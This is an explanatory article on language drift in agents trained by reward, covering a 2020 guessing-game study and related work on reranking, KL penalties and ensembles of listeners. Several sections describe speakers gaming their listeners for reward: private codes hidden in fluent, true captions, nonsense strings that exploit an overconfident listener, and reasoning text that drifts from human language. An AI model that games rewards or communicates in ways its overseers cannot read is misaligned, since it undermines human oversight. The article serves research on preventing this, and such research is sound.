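# Reranking as a limit on language drift in agents trained by reward (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman 2020)

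## The guessing game and the problem of language drift

Language drift is the movement of an AI agent's messages away from human language while reward trains the agent to do a task. At DeepMind, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) studied it in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* with a guessing game in which one program, the speaker, describes a picture and a listener has to pick that picture out of two. Their speaker started as a captioner, a model that had learned from human captions to describe a single image and had no information about the game. On difficult pairs, people playing as listener found the right picture 78% of the time before any reward training, but only 62% after reward for correct guesses had changed the captioner without any constraint. Random guessing gives 50%. To limit the drift, they froze the captioner and used reward to train only a reranker,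 a small model that chooses one of the captioner's sampled sentences. With the best reranker, people were right 86% of the time.

The models of 2020 were small, but the mechanism is still a concern. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller 2026) takes the term "language drift" from the 2020 paper and proves that reward for a correct final answer alone does not limit how far a reasoning model's written reasoning can drift from human language.

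### Why reward can change what words mean

The guessing game is a variant of the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One player sees something the other does not and sends a message, and the other acts on the message. Both win if the action fits what the first player saw. Any code works as long as both players use it.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built such a game from photographs. A sender saw two images, one of them marked as the target, and could send a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. A receiver saw the same two images and had to guess which was the target. Both players got 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The symbols had no meaning at the start, but after training nearly every pair of agents succeeded in 99% or 100% of test games. One sender design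 reached that rate with only two symbols for pictures of 463 kinds of object, roughly one for living things and one for everything else.

High reward is therefore poor evidence that a code resembles a language. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found the same in a question-and-answer game about 64 objects that differed in colour, shape and style. Given a large vocabulary, the answering agent mostly ignored the question and sent a pair of symbols that stood for the whole object. The pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1), for example, both meant a filled red triangle. The agents earned near-perfect rewards in training, but their success fell to 25.6% on combinations of attributes they had not seen.

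Those agents started from nothing, so it is no great surprise that they did not arrive at English. It is less obvious why agents that start with English should lose it. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, explain this with a game small enough to solve by hand. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The listener then pushes a red or a blue button. The expected reward is

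$$\sum_{o,m,a} p(o)\,I(m \mid o)\,E(a \mid m)\,R(o,a)$$

where $I$ is the speaker's probability of sending message $m$ after observation $o$, and $E$ is the listener's probability of taking action $a$ after hearing $m$. The reward $R$ depends on the observation and the action, and the message does not enter into it. Two codes therefore earn the maximum. One is English. In the other, the listener pushes blue on hearing "push red", and the speaker makes up for it by sending "push red" whenever blue is the right button.

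The code that a speaker and listener settle on depends on where they start. Jacob and colleagues describe each player by one number, the probability that it follows English usage. Training on reward raises the speaker's number if the listener's is above one half and lowers it if the listener's is below. The listener's number depends on the speaker's in the same way. If the two numbers add up to less than 1 at the start, the pair ends with the meanings swapped. For example, a listener might obey "push red" 60% of the time, while the speaker uses the phrase properly only 30% of the time. Their numbers add up to 0.9, so if they are trained together, they settle on the swapped code. If the listener stays fixed at 60%, however, training takes the speaker all the way to English. The proof covers only players this simple, but it shows that when both players learn, they can settle on a different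 code from the one they started with.

Practitioners had already seen language drift in larger models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents on 5,808 human negotiations and then let them practise bargaining for reward. Updating both agents made their messages diverge from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed. They also followed every four updates on reward with one update on the human dialogues.

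### Drift in a translation game

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no single right sentence to compare a message with. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, therefore used translation. Their first model translated French into English, and their second translated that English into German. After training both models on human translations, they trained the two together on captions of photographs. The first model's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. This reward did not measure the quality of the English, but the data included a human English version of every caption, so they could check whether the model's English had drifted.

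They scored both languages with BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality. BLEU measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine's output also occur in a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A good paraphrase can score badly, so small differences in BLEU are weak evidence of a difference in quality. A large fall by the same system on the same sentences is stronger evidence.

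| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None on the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| French–English model frozen, English–German model trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| The same, with image grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| The same, with a language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| The same, with both | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Reward training raised German BLEU from 16.30 to 24.51 while English BLEU fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One English message about an old man in a black jacket left out the man and ended in "table table table", but the German model still supplied the word for "man". In another case, the two models had come to use "punk" for "child", a pairing that occurs nowhere in their training data. The first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 development sentences that had "child" in the human English.

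Most of the improvement did not require changing the English. With the English frozen, training the German model alone raised its score to 22.37 (second row of the table), achieving about three quarters of the drifting pair's gain.

Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the reward. The first was the log probability of the English message under a separate language model, which is high for sentences that look like ordinary English. The second, image grounding, used a model that matches captions to photographs to reward the translator for messages that fitted the photograph. With a language model trained on photo captions, the two together brought the English BLEU score back to 26.24, close to where it began. Most of that gain came from the language model, and the images added a little over one point. With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the score recovered less, to 21.63, and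 the images added two points.

BLEU probably understates how much the images helped, because a sentence can be ordinary English and still be about the wrong thing. Some swaps of the "punk" kind remained with the language model alone, but Lee and colleagues saw none after adding the images. The restrained systems also produced better German than the free one, so drift was not necessary to do the task well in this game.

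### The game of 2020

These additions still let reward change the model that wrote the English, and relied on other terms in the reward to limit its drift. Lazaridou and colleagues wanted to compare this approach with leaving the captioner unchanged, in a task where a person could play the listener.

In the game, the speaker sees two images, a target and a distractor, and sends the listener a sentence about the target. The listener sees the same two images without being told which is the target, and chooses one. A correct choice earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. There were no examples of people playing the game to train on. The only English data were captions that people had written for single images, without seeing a distractor.

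The images come from Abstract Scenes, a collection that Zitnick and Parikh made with online workers in *Bringing Semantics Into Focus Using Visual Abstraction* (2013). Workers dragged clip art onto a background of grass and sky to show a boy and a girl, Mike and Jenny, playing outside. Other workers described the scenes, and a third group drew new scenes from the descriptions, which gave 1,002 sets of ten scenes with similar content. The 2020 experiments used these roughly 10,000 images with about six captions each. Captions of the same scene pick out different things, whereas captions of ordinary photographs often repeat one prominent feature. For example, one caption of a scene describes Jenny as afraid of a bear, another places the children beside a fire, and a third mentions only that they are sitting.

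Lazaridou and colleagues used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They built an easy set and a difficult set from the test images, each with 1,000 pairs, based on how similar the target and the distractor were.

Before training any agents on the game, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman tested how well people could play it. A human speaker sent one of the target image's existing captions, and a human listener guessed which image was the target. In one condition, the speaker could not see the distractor and so sent a caption at random. In the other, the speaker saw both images and chose the caption that best told them apart.

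| Human speaker sends | Easy pairs | Difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A random true caption | 92% | 81% |
| A chosen true caption | 100% | 97% |

Every caption in this test was human English and belonged to the target image, so the sixteen-point gap on difficult pairs does not come from grammar or accuracy. Saying that two children are sitting does not help if they are sitting in both pictures, but mentioning a bear identifies the target if the other picture has no bear. A captioner that sees only the target cannot tell which of these facts will be useful, however good its English. Learning from the game could teach it which facts to mention, and the gap is the room for improvement. The size of the gap is approximate because each condition had only 50 rounds, which leaves a margin of about ten points either side of the 81%.

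The 97% also supports using a reranker, because the human speaker reached it by choosing among existing captions, without writing any new sentences. For these images, at least, the captions nearly always included one that would do, so the speaker only had to pick it.

### Learning how to write and learning what to say

Lazaridou and colleagues divide the speaker's job into structural and functional learning. In structural learning, the speaker learns how English is written by predicting human captions one word at a time, which produces the captioner. In functional learning, it learns what to say from the reward for success in the game. In the human check, both speakers had the structural knowledge they needed, but only the one who could see the distractor could fit the message to its purpose in the game.

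The speaker is a standard captioning network for its time. An image network, already trained to recognise objects, turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network uses them to write the sentence word by word. The listener network turns the sentence into a list of numbers of the same kind and picks the image whose numbers match it best.

Functional learning uses REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The speaker samples a message $m$ according to its current probabilities, the listener guesses, and the reward $r$ comes back. Training then reduces the loss

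$$-r \sum_i \log p(m_i \mid m_{<i}, u)$$

where $m_i$ is the $i$-th word, $m_{<i}$ the words before it and $u$ the image input. If the guess was right, $r$ is +1 and the update makes every word of that message more probable in its place. If the guess was wrong, every word becomes less probable. The rule gives a useful word and an idle one the same credit, because the reward arrives only at the end and applies to the whole message. It also contains no term for English. A string of nonsense that leads the listener to the right picture gains probability exactly as a good sentence does.

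The choice of listener therefore matters a great deal. A person would be the ideal source of reward, but training takes far more games than people can reasonably play, so a model is used instead. Lazaridou and colleagues built two kinds of listener. The joint listener trains together with the speaker, as was usual in research on invented codes, and learns from the speaker's messages which picture they go with. Its interpretations can therefore change along with the speaker's use of words, like those of the listener in the two-button game. The fixed listener trains beforehand on human captions and then does not change. For its training, Lazaridou and colleagues chose the target's caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, allowing for length. They expected this listener to leave less room for drift because its interpretations come from human sentences and cannot shift.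 They also used it to test every speaker, including those that had trained with a joint listener.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman distinguish three ways a speaker's messages can drift from human language, and they measure each separately. Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar, as when the speaker repeats "table". Semantic drift is a loss of the literal match between a message and the image it describes, as when the speaker uses "punk" to mean a child. Pragmatic drift is a difference between how the speaker's partner interprets a message and how a person interprets it, which can occur even when the message is good English and true of the image.

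## Training the speaker, and how well people understood it

Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers for this game in several ways. The methods differ mainly in which weights the reward can change. Weights are the numbers in a network that training adjusts.

### Reward alone and captions alone

One speaker began with no English and learned from reward only, which set all the weights of the network that wrote its messages. It saw both images and sent strings of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The experiment extends the one-symbol game of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni to longer messages, with a similar outcome: the speaker and its joint listener succeeded on 98% of difficult pairs. People who received the same messages were right 50% of the time, which is chance.

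The captioner is the opposite case, since reward changes none of its weights. It learns by minimising

$$L^{\text{structural}} = -\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, u_t)$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th word of a human caption and $u_t$ is the target image. The captioner's vocabulary has 2,685 words. When it wrote greedily, taking the most probable word at each step, people found the right picture 78% of the time, close to the 81% for random human captions. Its English was therefore nearly as useful as a person's.

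### Letting reward change the captioner

The simplest way to add the game is to fine-tune the finished captioner on reward. This changes both the network that writes the sentences and the image network beneath it. The speaker still receives only the target image, because the captioner was built to take one image, so it gets information about distractors only through the reward. It can learn which facts tend to separate pictures in general, but it cannot tailor a message to a particular pair. This unconstrained training lowered people's success from 78% to 62%.

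To hold the speaker closer to English, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. They took the idea from Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, who penalised

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_m q(m) \log \frac{q(m)}{p(m)}$$

Here $q(m)$ is the probability that the speaker sends message $m$, and $p(m)$ is its probability under a model of ordinary language. The penalty is large if the speaker often sends messages that are improbable under the language model. Havrylov and Titov called this a weak form of grounding, because a message can look like English even if the speaker uses "red" to mean something else. In the 2020 version, the penalty compares the fine-tuned speaker with the model before fine-tuning, and has a weight of 0.1. The penalty raised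 the speaker's success with people from 62% to 69%, nine points below the captioner's.

Havrylov and Titov suggested a more direct remedy, which is to keep training the speaker on captions while it plays. This is multi-task training. Its loss is

$$\lambda_f L^{\text{functional}} + \lambda_s L^{\text{structural}}$$

where $L^{\text{functional}}$ is the REINFORCE loss on the game's reward and the two $\lambda$s set how much each part counts. Lazaridou and colleagues fixed $\lambda_f$ at 1 and tried 0.1 and 1 for $\lambda_s$. Reward and captions now pull on the same weights. With $\lambda_s = 0.1$, the speaker succeeded 94% of the time with its joint listener and 71% with people. Counting captions ten times as heavily gave 90% and 69%, so it did not make the messages any easier for people to understand.

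### Reranking the captioner's sentences

In a reranking speaker, the captioner, including its image network, stays frozen and samples 20 sentences about the target for each game. The reranker gives each sentence $s$ a probability $\pi(s \mid u, t)$, where $u$ is the pair of images and $t$ is the index of the target, and the speaker sends the one with the highest probability.

Fine-tuning uses the reward to train the speaker's choice among 2,685 words at every step, whereas reranking uses it to train a single choice among 20 complete sentences. The reranker can also take the distractor into account without any change to the captioner's input.

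Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman built two rerankers. In the product of experts, the probability of a sentence is proportional to

$$p(s \mid u, t)^{\lambda_f}\; p(s \mid u_t)^{\lambda_s}$$

The factor $p(s \mid u_t)$ is the captioner's probability for the sentence, rescaled so that the probabilities of the 20 samples add up to 1. The factor $p(s \mid u, t)$ is the part that reward trains. To compute it, the reranker combines the two images into one list of numbers, turns each sentence's words, ignoring their order, into another list, and measures how well the lists match. Because the factors are multiplied, a sentence needs a reasonable score on both. Again $\lambda_f$ is 1. If $\lambda_s$ is 0, the captioner supplies the candidates, but its probabilities don't affect the choice among them.

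The noisy-channel reranker uses Bayes' rule to split the choice differently:

$$\pi(s \mid u, t) \propto p(t \mid s, u)\; p(s \mid u_t)$$

The factor $p(t \mid s, u)$ is the probability that a listener who reads $s$ will pick the target. The reranker matches the sentence against each image separately and converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The reranker is the speaker's own model of the listener, and the part that reward trains. The captioner's probability acts as a prior that favours ordinary descriptions of the picture.

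An example with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose both pictures show Mike and Jenny sitting by a fire, but only the target has a bear, and the fire is easier to see in the target. For simplicity, the captioner produces three sentences instead of 20.

| Caption (invented example) | Prior | Probability of picking the target | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike and Jenny are sitting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
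| Jenny is scared of the bear | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| There is a fire | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The bear caption scores highest, at 0.42, although the captioner alone gives a higher probability to the caption that says the children are sitting. The margin is small enough that priors of 0.55 and 0.25 for the first two captions would reverse the result. The sitting caption would then win by 0.275 to 0.225, and the listener would have to guess.

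The noisy channel has less freedom than the product of experts. If it scores a sentence as fitting both pictures equally well, the listener factor is one half for any pair. The product of experts scores a sentence against the pair as a whole, so reward can teach it to favour a sentence for certain pairs even if the words fit both pictures. A joint listener could learn to use this habit to identify the right picture, but a person could not. This may partly explain why the two rerankers performed differently with people.

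### Earlier captioners that sampled and reranked

Choosing among a captioner's samples was not new in 2020. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, did it with the same clip-art scenes. They sampled sentences from a captioner and scored each one by

$$p_{\text{speaker}}^{\lambda}\; p_{\text{listener}}^{1-\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{speaker}}$ is the captioner's probability for the sentence and $p_{\text{listener}}$ the probability that a model listener picks the target. The model listener had learned from ordinary captions paired with random distractors. In their tests, people found the right picture 81% of the time, compared with 64% for the captioner alone. Andreas and Klein warned that choosing sentences only to please a learned listener might turn up ones that get the right response but no longer resemble human language. In practice,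 sentences chosen by the listener alone were somewhat less fluent, and a weight of just 0.02 on the captioner brought the fluency ratings back to the captioner's own level of 4.8 out of 5.

Other researchers derived the listener from the captioner. Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, compared the probabilities a captioner assigns to a sentence given the target and given the distractor. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, used the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a speaker reasons about a listener who reasons about a literal speaker. Their speaker chooses an utterance with probability proportional to the listener's probability of picking the target, raised to a power, times a prior over utterances. The noisy channel has the same form,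 with the power set to 1 and the captioner as the prior.

Lazaridou and colleagues added a way for the speaker to learn its model of the listener from reward. The speaker needs to know only whether each guess was right, not how the listener works, so in principle a person could supply the reward. However, the training favours any scores that win games, whether or not they predict the listener's choices. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, later trained an internal listener directly to predict the real one's choices. After training on difficult pictures, their speaker succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 87% when it reranked with a copy of the real listener. A speaker can therefore rerank with a learned model about as well as with the original, although in their system reward also changed the speaker's own weights.

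### How well people understood each speaker

All the speakers in the following table faced the same difficult pairs, first with their joint listeners and then with people.

| Speaker | What reward changes | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | The message writer, from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Greedy captioner | Nothing | 77% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | The captioner | 82% | 62% |
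| Fine-tuned, with KL penalty | The captioner | 79% | 69% |
| Multi-task, $\lambda_s = 0.1$ | The captioner | 94% | 71% |
| Product of experts, $\lambda_s = 0$ | The reranker | 92% | 81% |
| Noisy channel | The reranker | 83% | 86% |

Reranking with the noisy channel scored eleven points lower than multi-task training when paired with the joint listener, but fifteen points higher when paired with people. The speaker with the highest score in training was the one that people could not understand at all.

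Each human figure comes from 400 judgements, so its standard error is about two points, and the difference between two speakers has a standard error of about three. The noisy channel led the greedy captioner by eight points, which Lazaridou and colleagues found significant at the 0.005 level. Among the speakers that did not draw on human captions of the test images, only the noisy channel beat the greedy captioner significantly. The product of experts led the greedy captioner by three points, which could easily be chance. Its gap to the noisy channel is also uncertain, and shrank to one point when both trained with the fixed listener instead. These standard errors cover only the sampling of judgements, not how much the results would vary if the speakers were trained again from a different start.

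Differences between annotators could explain part of the gap between rerankers and fine-tuned speakers. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman collected the human judgements in three sessions and mixed similar models within each, to stop annotators from getting used to one model's habits. The captioners and rerankers shared a session, but the fine-tuned and multi-task speakers had a separate one. Differences between annotators probably explain little of the gap, because the fixed listener, which is the same for every speaker, gave similar results. It was right 84% of the time with the noisy channel, 71% with multi-task training and 63% with fine-tuning without the penalty, all within two points of the human figures. The exception is fine-tuning with the penalty, where the fixed listener was right 77% of the time and people 69%.

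The rerankers also saw the distractor, which the fine-tuned speakers did not. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, point out this difference and regard reranking as a separate kind of improvement that can be combined with other training methods. The noisy channel's gain over the captioner therefore shows that reward can teach a speaker to use the distractor without hurting its English, but not that freezing the weights produced the gain. The fall from 78% to 62% under fine-tuning is better evidence about the role of the weights. The captioner and the fine-tuned speaker both saw only the target, so the fall shows that changing the weights made the messages harder for people to understand.

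### Why choosing among samples limits drift

Lazaridou and colleagues give no mathematical limit on how far a reranker can drift, but one follows from the way it works. For a given pair of images, let $p(s)$ be the captioner's probability of writing sentence $s$, and $q(s)$ the probability that the speaker sends it after choosing from $n$ independent samples. The speaker can send $s$ only if at least one of the samples is $s$. Each sample is $s$ with probability $p(s)$, so the chance that at least one of them is $s$ cannot exceed $n\,p(s)$. Hence $q(s) \le n\,p(s)$, and

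$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s)} \le \sum_s q(s) \ln n = \ln n$$

For 20 samples, the limit is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). It does not depend on the reward or the scoring rule, so it holds however long the reranker trains and however odd its joint listener becomes. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a limit, because a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty.

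A tighter limit exists for a speaker that always sends the highest-scoring sample. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the divergence is then at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 2.05 nats for 20 samples. Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues showed that the true divergence can be much smaller. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, for example, it never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples there are. Their proof assumes that no two sentences have the same score, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the result to a more realistic case in which scores can coincide.

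The limit protects well against nonsense. A garbled string that the captioner produces once in a million samples can appear in at most 20 of every million messages. The limit protects less well against mistakes that the captioner already makes fairly often. If 3% of its samples are false of the picture, a set of 20 will include at least one false sample 46% of the time, and a badly trained reranker could send a false one whenever the set includes one. The limit also does not stop a speaker and a joint listener from attaching private meanings to true sentences.

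### The cost of a frozen captioner

A reranker cannot send a sentence that the captioner never samples. A sentence that the captioner writes 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of being among 20 samples. When Andreas and Klein varied the number of samples, people were right 66% of the time with one sample, 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

Vedantam and colleagues also found that sampling limited reranking more than listener quality did. In their task of telling similar bird species apart, a version of Andreas and Klein's method needed 100 samples to do about as well as Vedantam and colleagues' word-by-word search, which tracked 10 partial sentences. The search can reach sentences that the captioner would rarely sample, but when they gave too little weight to ordinary captioning, the search produced badly formed sentences more readily than reranking did.

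Better candidates helped in the 2020 game too. When Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman gave the rerankers human captions of the target to choose from, success with people rose from 81% to 93% for the product of experts and from 86% to 88% for the noisy channel. They expected lower success with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose text is less tied to the situation, because few of its samples might suit the game and training on reward could not improve them while the model's weights were frozen.

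## Checking whether the messages still mean what they say

When a person picks the wrong picture, the message may have been garbled, wrong about the target, or true but unhelpful. Lazaridou and colleagues scored messages automatically for fluency and for how well they fit the picture. They designed a separate test for meanings that only the speaker and its joint listener share.

### Fluency and fit to the picture

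The measure of structural drift is the log probability of a message under a language model that sees no image:

$$\log p(m) = \sum_i \log p(m_i \mid m_{<i})$$

A score closer to zero means more ordinary English. The measure of semantic drift, $\log p(m \mid i)$, uses a language model that is also given the target image $i$, so a message scores well only if it is a likely description of that image. Two simpler measures are the shares of a message's words and three-word sequences that also occur in human captions of the target. The single-word measure ignores common words such as "the".

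| Speaker | $\log p(m)$ | $\log p(m \mid i)$ | Words shared | Three-word sequences shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy captioner | −8.63 | −7.72 | 73% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 33% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 70% | 22% |
| Multi-task, $\lambda_s = 0.1$ | −18.08 | −19.67 | 78% | 18% |
| Multi-task, $\lambda_s = 1$ | −10.68 | −10.64 | 63% | 18% |
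| Product of experts, $\lambda_s = 0$ | −10.18 | −8.79 | 71% | 24% |
| Product of experts, $\lambda_s = 1$ | −8.95 | −7.94 | 78% | 30% |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 76% | 30% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a typical noisy-channel message is about four times less probable than a typical greedy caption, and a typical message from the speaker with the KL penalty is about 23 times less probable. The score of −442 comes from a speaker that had stopped writing sentences. For a picture of a campsite, it wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Long messages score lower because the measure adds up the words' log probabilities, but length does not explain a score this low. A model that gave each of the captioner's 2,685 words the same probability would score a 25-word message, the length of the longest human caption, at about −197.

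For the same campsite, the multi-task speaker with $\lambda_s = 0.1$ wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent". Most of the words suit the picture, but their order makes no sense. The table shows the same pattern, since 78% of this speaker's words appear in the human captions but only 18% of its three-word sequences do. This speaker is the only one whose messages became less probable when the language model could see the target.

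The product of experts with $\lambda_s = 0$ wrote "the tent is in the tree", a grammatical sentence that uses "tree" for the ground. Its captioner was frozen, so training on the reward cannot have changed how the captioner uses the word. More likely, the captioner sometimes produces such sentences by mistake and the reranker learned to choose them.

The rerankers have the best $\log p(m \mid i)$ of all the speakers trained on reward, but Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman point out that this is partly because the captioner that supplies the rerankers' sentences is the same kind of model as the one that computes the score. Word overlap with the human captions is a more independent check, and the noisy channel does as well as the captioner on it. But the captions don't mention everything true of the picture, so word overlap penalises a correct remark about a detail that nobody described.

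Messages with better scores were not always easier to understand. Raising $\lambda_s$ from 0 to 1 brought the product of experts closer to ordinary captions on all four measures, but people's success rate fell from 81% to 78%. For each of nine speakers, Lazaridou and colleagues also compared the messages people understood with those they misunderstood. The two groups differed significantly in single-word overlap for six speakers, in $\log p(m)$ for three and in $\log p(m \mid i)$ for none. For the noisy channel, none of the four measures differed significantly between the groups. One likely reason is that all four ignore the distractor.

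### Private meanings in true captions

Pragmatic drift is harder to measure because it depends on how a person would interpret the message. Lazaridou and colleagues use the joint listener's success minus people's success as a proxy. To test whether pragmatic drift can occur on its own, they let a product-of-experts reranker choose only among human captions of the target, so every message was fluent and true regardless of the reward. The image networks normally stayed frozen while a reranker trained, but here they trained three versions, each letting the reward change more of the system than the last.

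| What trains during the game, besides the rest of the joint listener | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both image networks | 96% | 88% |

As more parts were trained together, the joint listener did better and human listeners did worse. In one test game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" although Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess, but the joint listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and joint listener had come to use the sentence to signal something it does not mention, such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

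Such a code could arise from a chance imbalance. Suppose that Mike has a hat in both pictures of many training pairs, and that early on the speaker happens to send a caption that says he has a hat for 60% of the darker targets and 40% of the lighter ones. If darker and lighter targets are equally common, the target is the darker picture in 60% of the games where the listener receives this caption, so the listener learns to choose the darker picture. The caption then earns +1 when the target is darker and −1 when it is lighter, so the speaker learns to send it only for darker targets. The speaker and listener now always succeed with this caption, but a person who reads it is right half the time. The caption would still pass every check of fluency and truth, because a person wrote it about the target picture.

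Lazaridou and colleagues call this a conceptual pact, a psychology term for a temporary agreement between two partners on what to call something. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human pairs, who shorten "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" to "the dinosaur". An outsider has a fair chance of understanding that label because it still relies on what "dinosaur" means, but nothing in "Mike has a hat" would lead an outsider to the darker picture.

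People's accuracy fell only slightly, from 92% to 88%. If each figure comes from 400 judgements, as in the main comparison, the fall is about two standard errors, so chance could explain it. A few private codes would also be enough to cause it. If people would otherwise have understood every message, ambiguous captions in 8% of the games would lower their accuracy by four points. The joint listener's eight-point rise is much larger than the sampling error on 1,000 test pairs, but some of it may come from better vision. The image networks had learned from photographs, so further training on clip art could help a listener even without a private code.

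The gap in accuracy between the joint listener and people is also an imperfect proxy for drift because it depends on how well the joint listener interprets English. When the speaker sent a random human caption, the joint listener was right 74% of the time and people 81%, a gap of −7 points with a speaker that had learned nothing and could not have drifted. A gap of zero therefore does not rule out drift, and a gap can widen just because the listener model improves.

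### Retraining with a fixed listener

Lazaridou and colleagues also retrained four speakers with the fixed listener, which cannot learn a private code, as the source of reward.

| Speaker | People, after joint training | People, after fixed-listener training | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Multi-task, $\lambda_s = 0.1$ | 71% | 68% | 80% |
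| Product of experts, $\lambda_s = 0$ | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy channel | 86% | 87% | 88% |

After the change, people understood the fine-tuned speaker six points better and the product of experts five points better. Each gain is just under two standard errors, so the evidence for it is moderate. The noisy channel hardly changed, perhaps because it had drifted little to begin with. The multi-task speaker did three points worse, which could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

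The last column shows a side effect of using the fixed listener to supply the reward. When that listener served only as a test, its success was within two points of people's with the multi-task speaker and both rerankers. After it had supplied the reward, its success was twelve points higher than people's with the multi-task speaker and seven points higher with the product of experts, but still differed by only one point with the noisy channel. The multi-task and product-of-experts speakers had apparently learned to send messages that suited this particular listener, so its success with them was no longer a good estimate of how well people would do.

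### Overconfident listeners

Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, found a much larger effect of this kind. Their speaker described one of three images of coloured shapes to a frozen listener trained on correct captions. The speaker saw no captions and learned only from the probability that the listener gave to the target image. One version of the speaker could use 15 tokens, the words and word pieces from which a model builds text, while another could use the roughly 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2.

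| Vocabulary | Training listener, training games | Training listener, new games | New listener, training games | New listener, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 37% | 36% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker had learned a code that worked on new pictures but only for the listener it had trained with. Only 1% of its tokens appeared in the captions. Testing on new games alone would not have revealed the problem, because success there was still 94%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

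Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the listener's overconfidence. The frozen listener had not been trained on most of the 51,000 tokens that could appear in a caption, but it still gave high-confidence answers to strings of them. The speaker could therefore search for strings that made this listener choose the right picture. A listener with low confidence on unfamiliar strings would have given the speaker little reward for using them.

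Their remedy was to average the probabilities from a group of listeners, called an ensemble. Each listener trained on different data from a different random start. The listeners agreed on ordinary captions but often disagreed on nonsense. If three listeners each give nearly all their probability to a different picture, the average is about one third for each, and the string earns no more reward than a guess would. With 30 listeners, the speaker did about as well with new listeners as with those it had trained with, and the share of its tokens that belonged to the captions' vocabulary rose from 1% to 48%. Using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to vary a single listener did not help.

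About half of the tokens still did not appear in the captions, and the speaker tended to repeat itself. Wang and colleagues tested the speaker only with other models, which had the same design and kind of training data as the ensemble. People might have understood it less well than those models did.

Freezing the listener, which keeps its interpretations stable, is still a common precaution. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, did so partly to limit semantic drift, although they note that a speaker can learn to exploit a fixed listener's quirks. Their speaker summarised a passage for a listener that then answered a question about it. Even with the listener frozen, a strong penalty on length made the summaries telegraphic, with few function words such as "the" and "of".

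### Ordinary instructions with shifted meanings

A meaning can also shift on the listener's side. Jacob and colleagues studied this in a strategy game where a speaker gives orders and a listener controls an army. The speaker could choose only from 500 human-written instructions, so its messages were always good English. Both models first learned from human games and then trained together on a reward for winning.

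To measure drift, Jacob and colleagues ordered the listener to build particular units and recorded what it built. For each kind of unit, they took the probability that the listener built something else, and added these up. A listener that always built what was ordered would score 0, and the jointly trained one scored 2.98. "Swordman" drifted more than other words, and the listener tended to build spearmen instead. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so a listener that built them by mistake won more often, and the reward reinforced the mistake.

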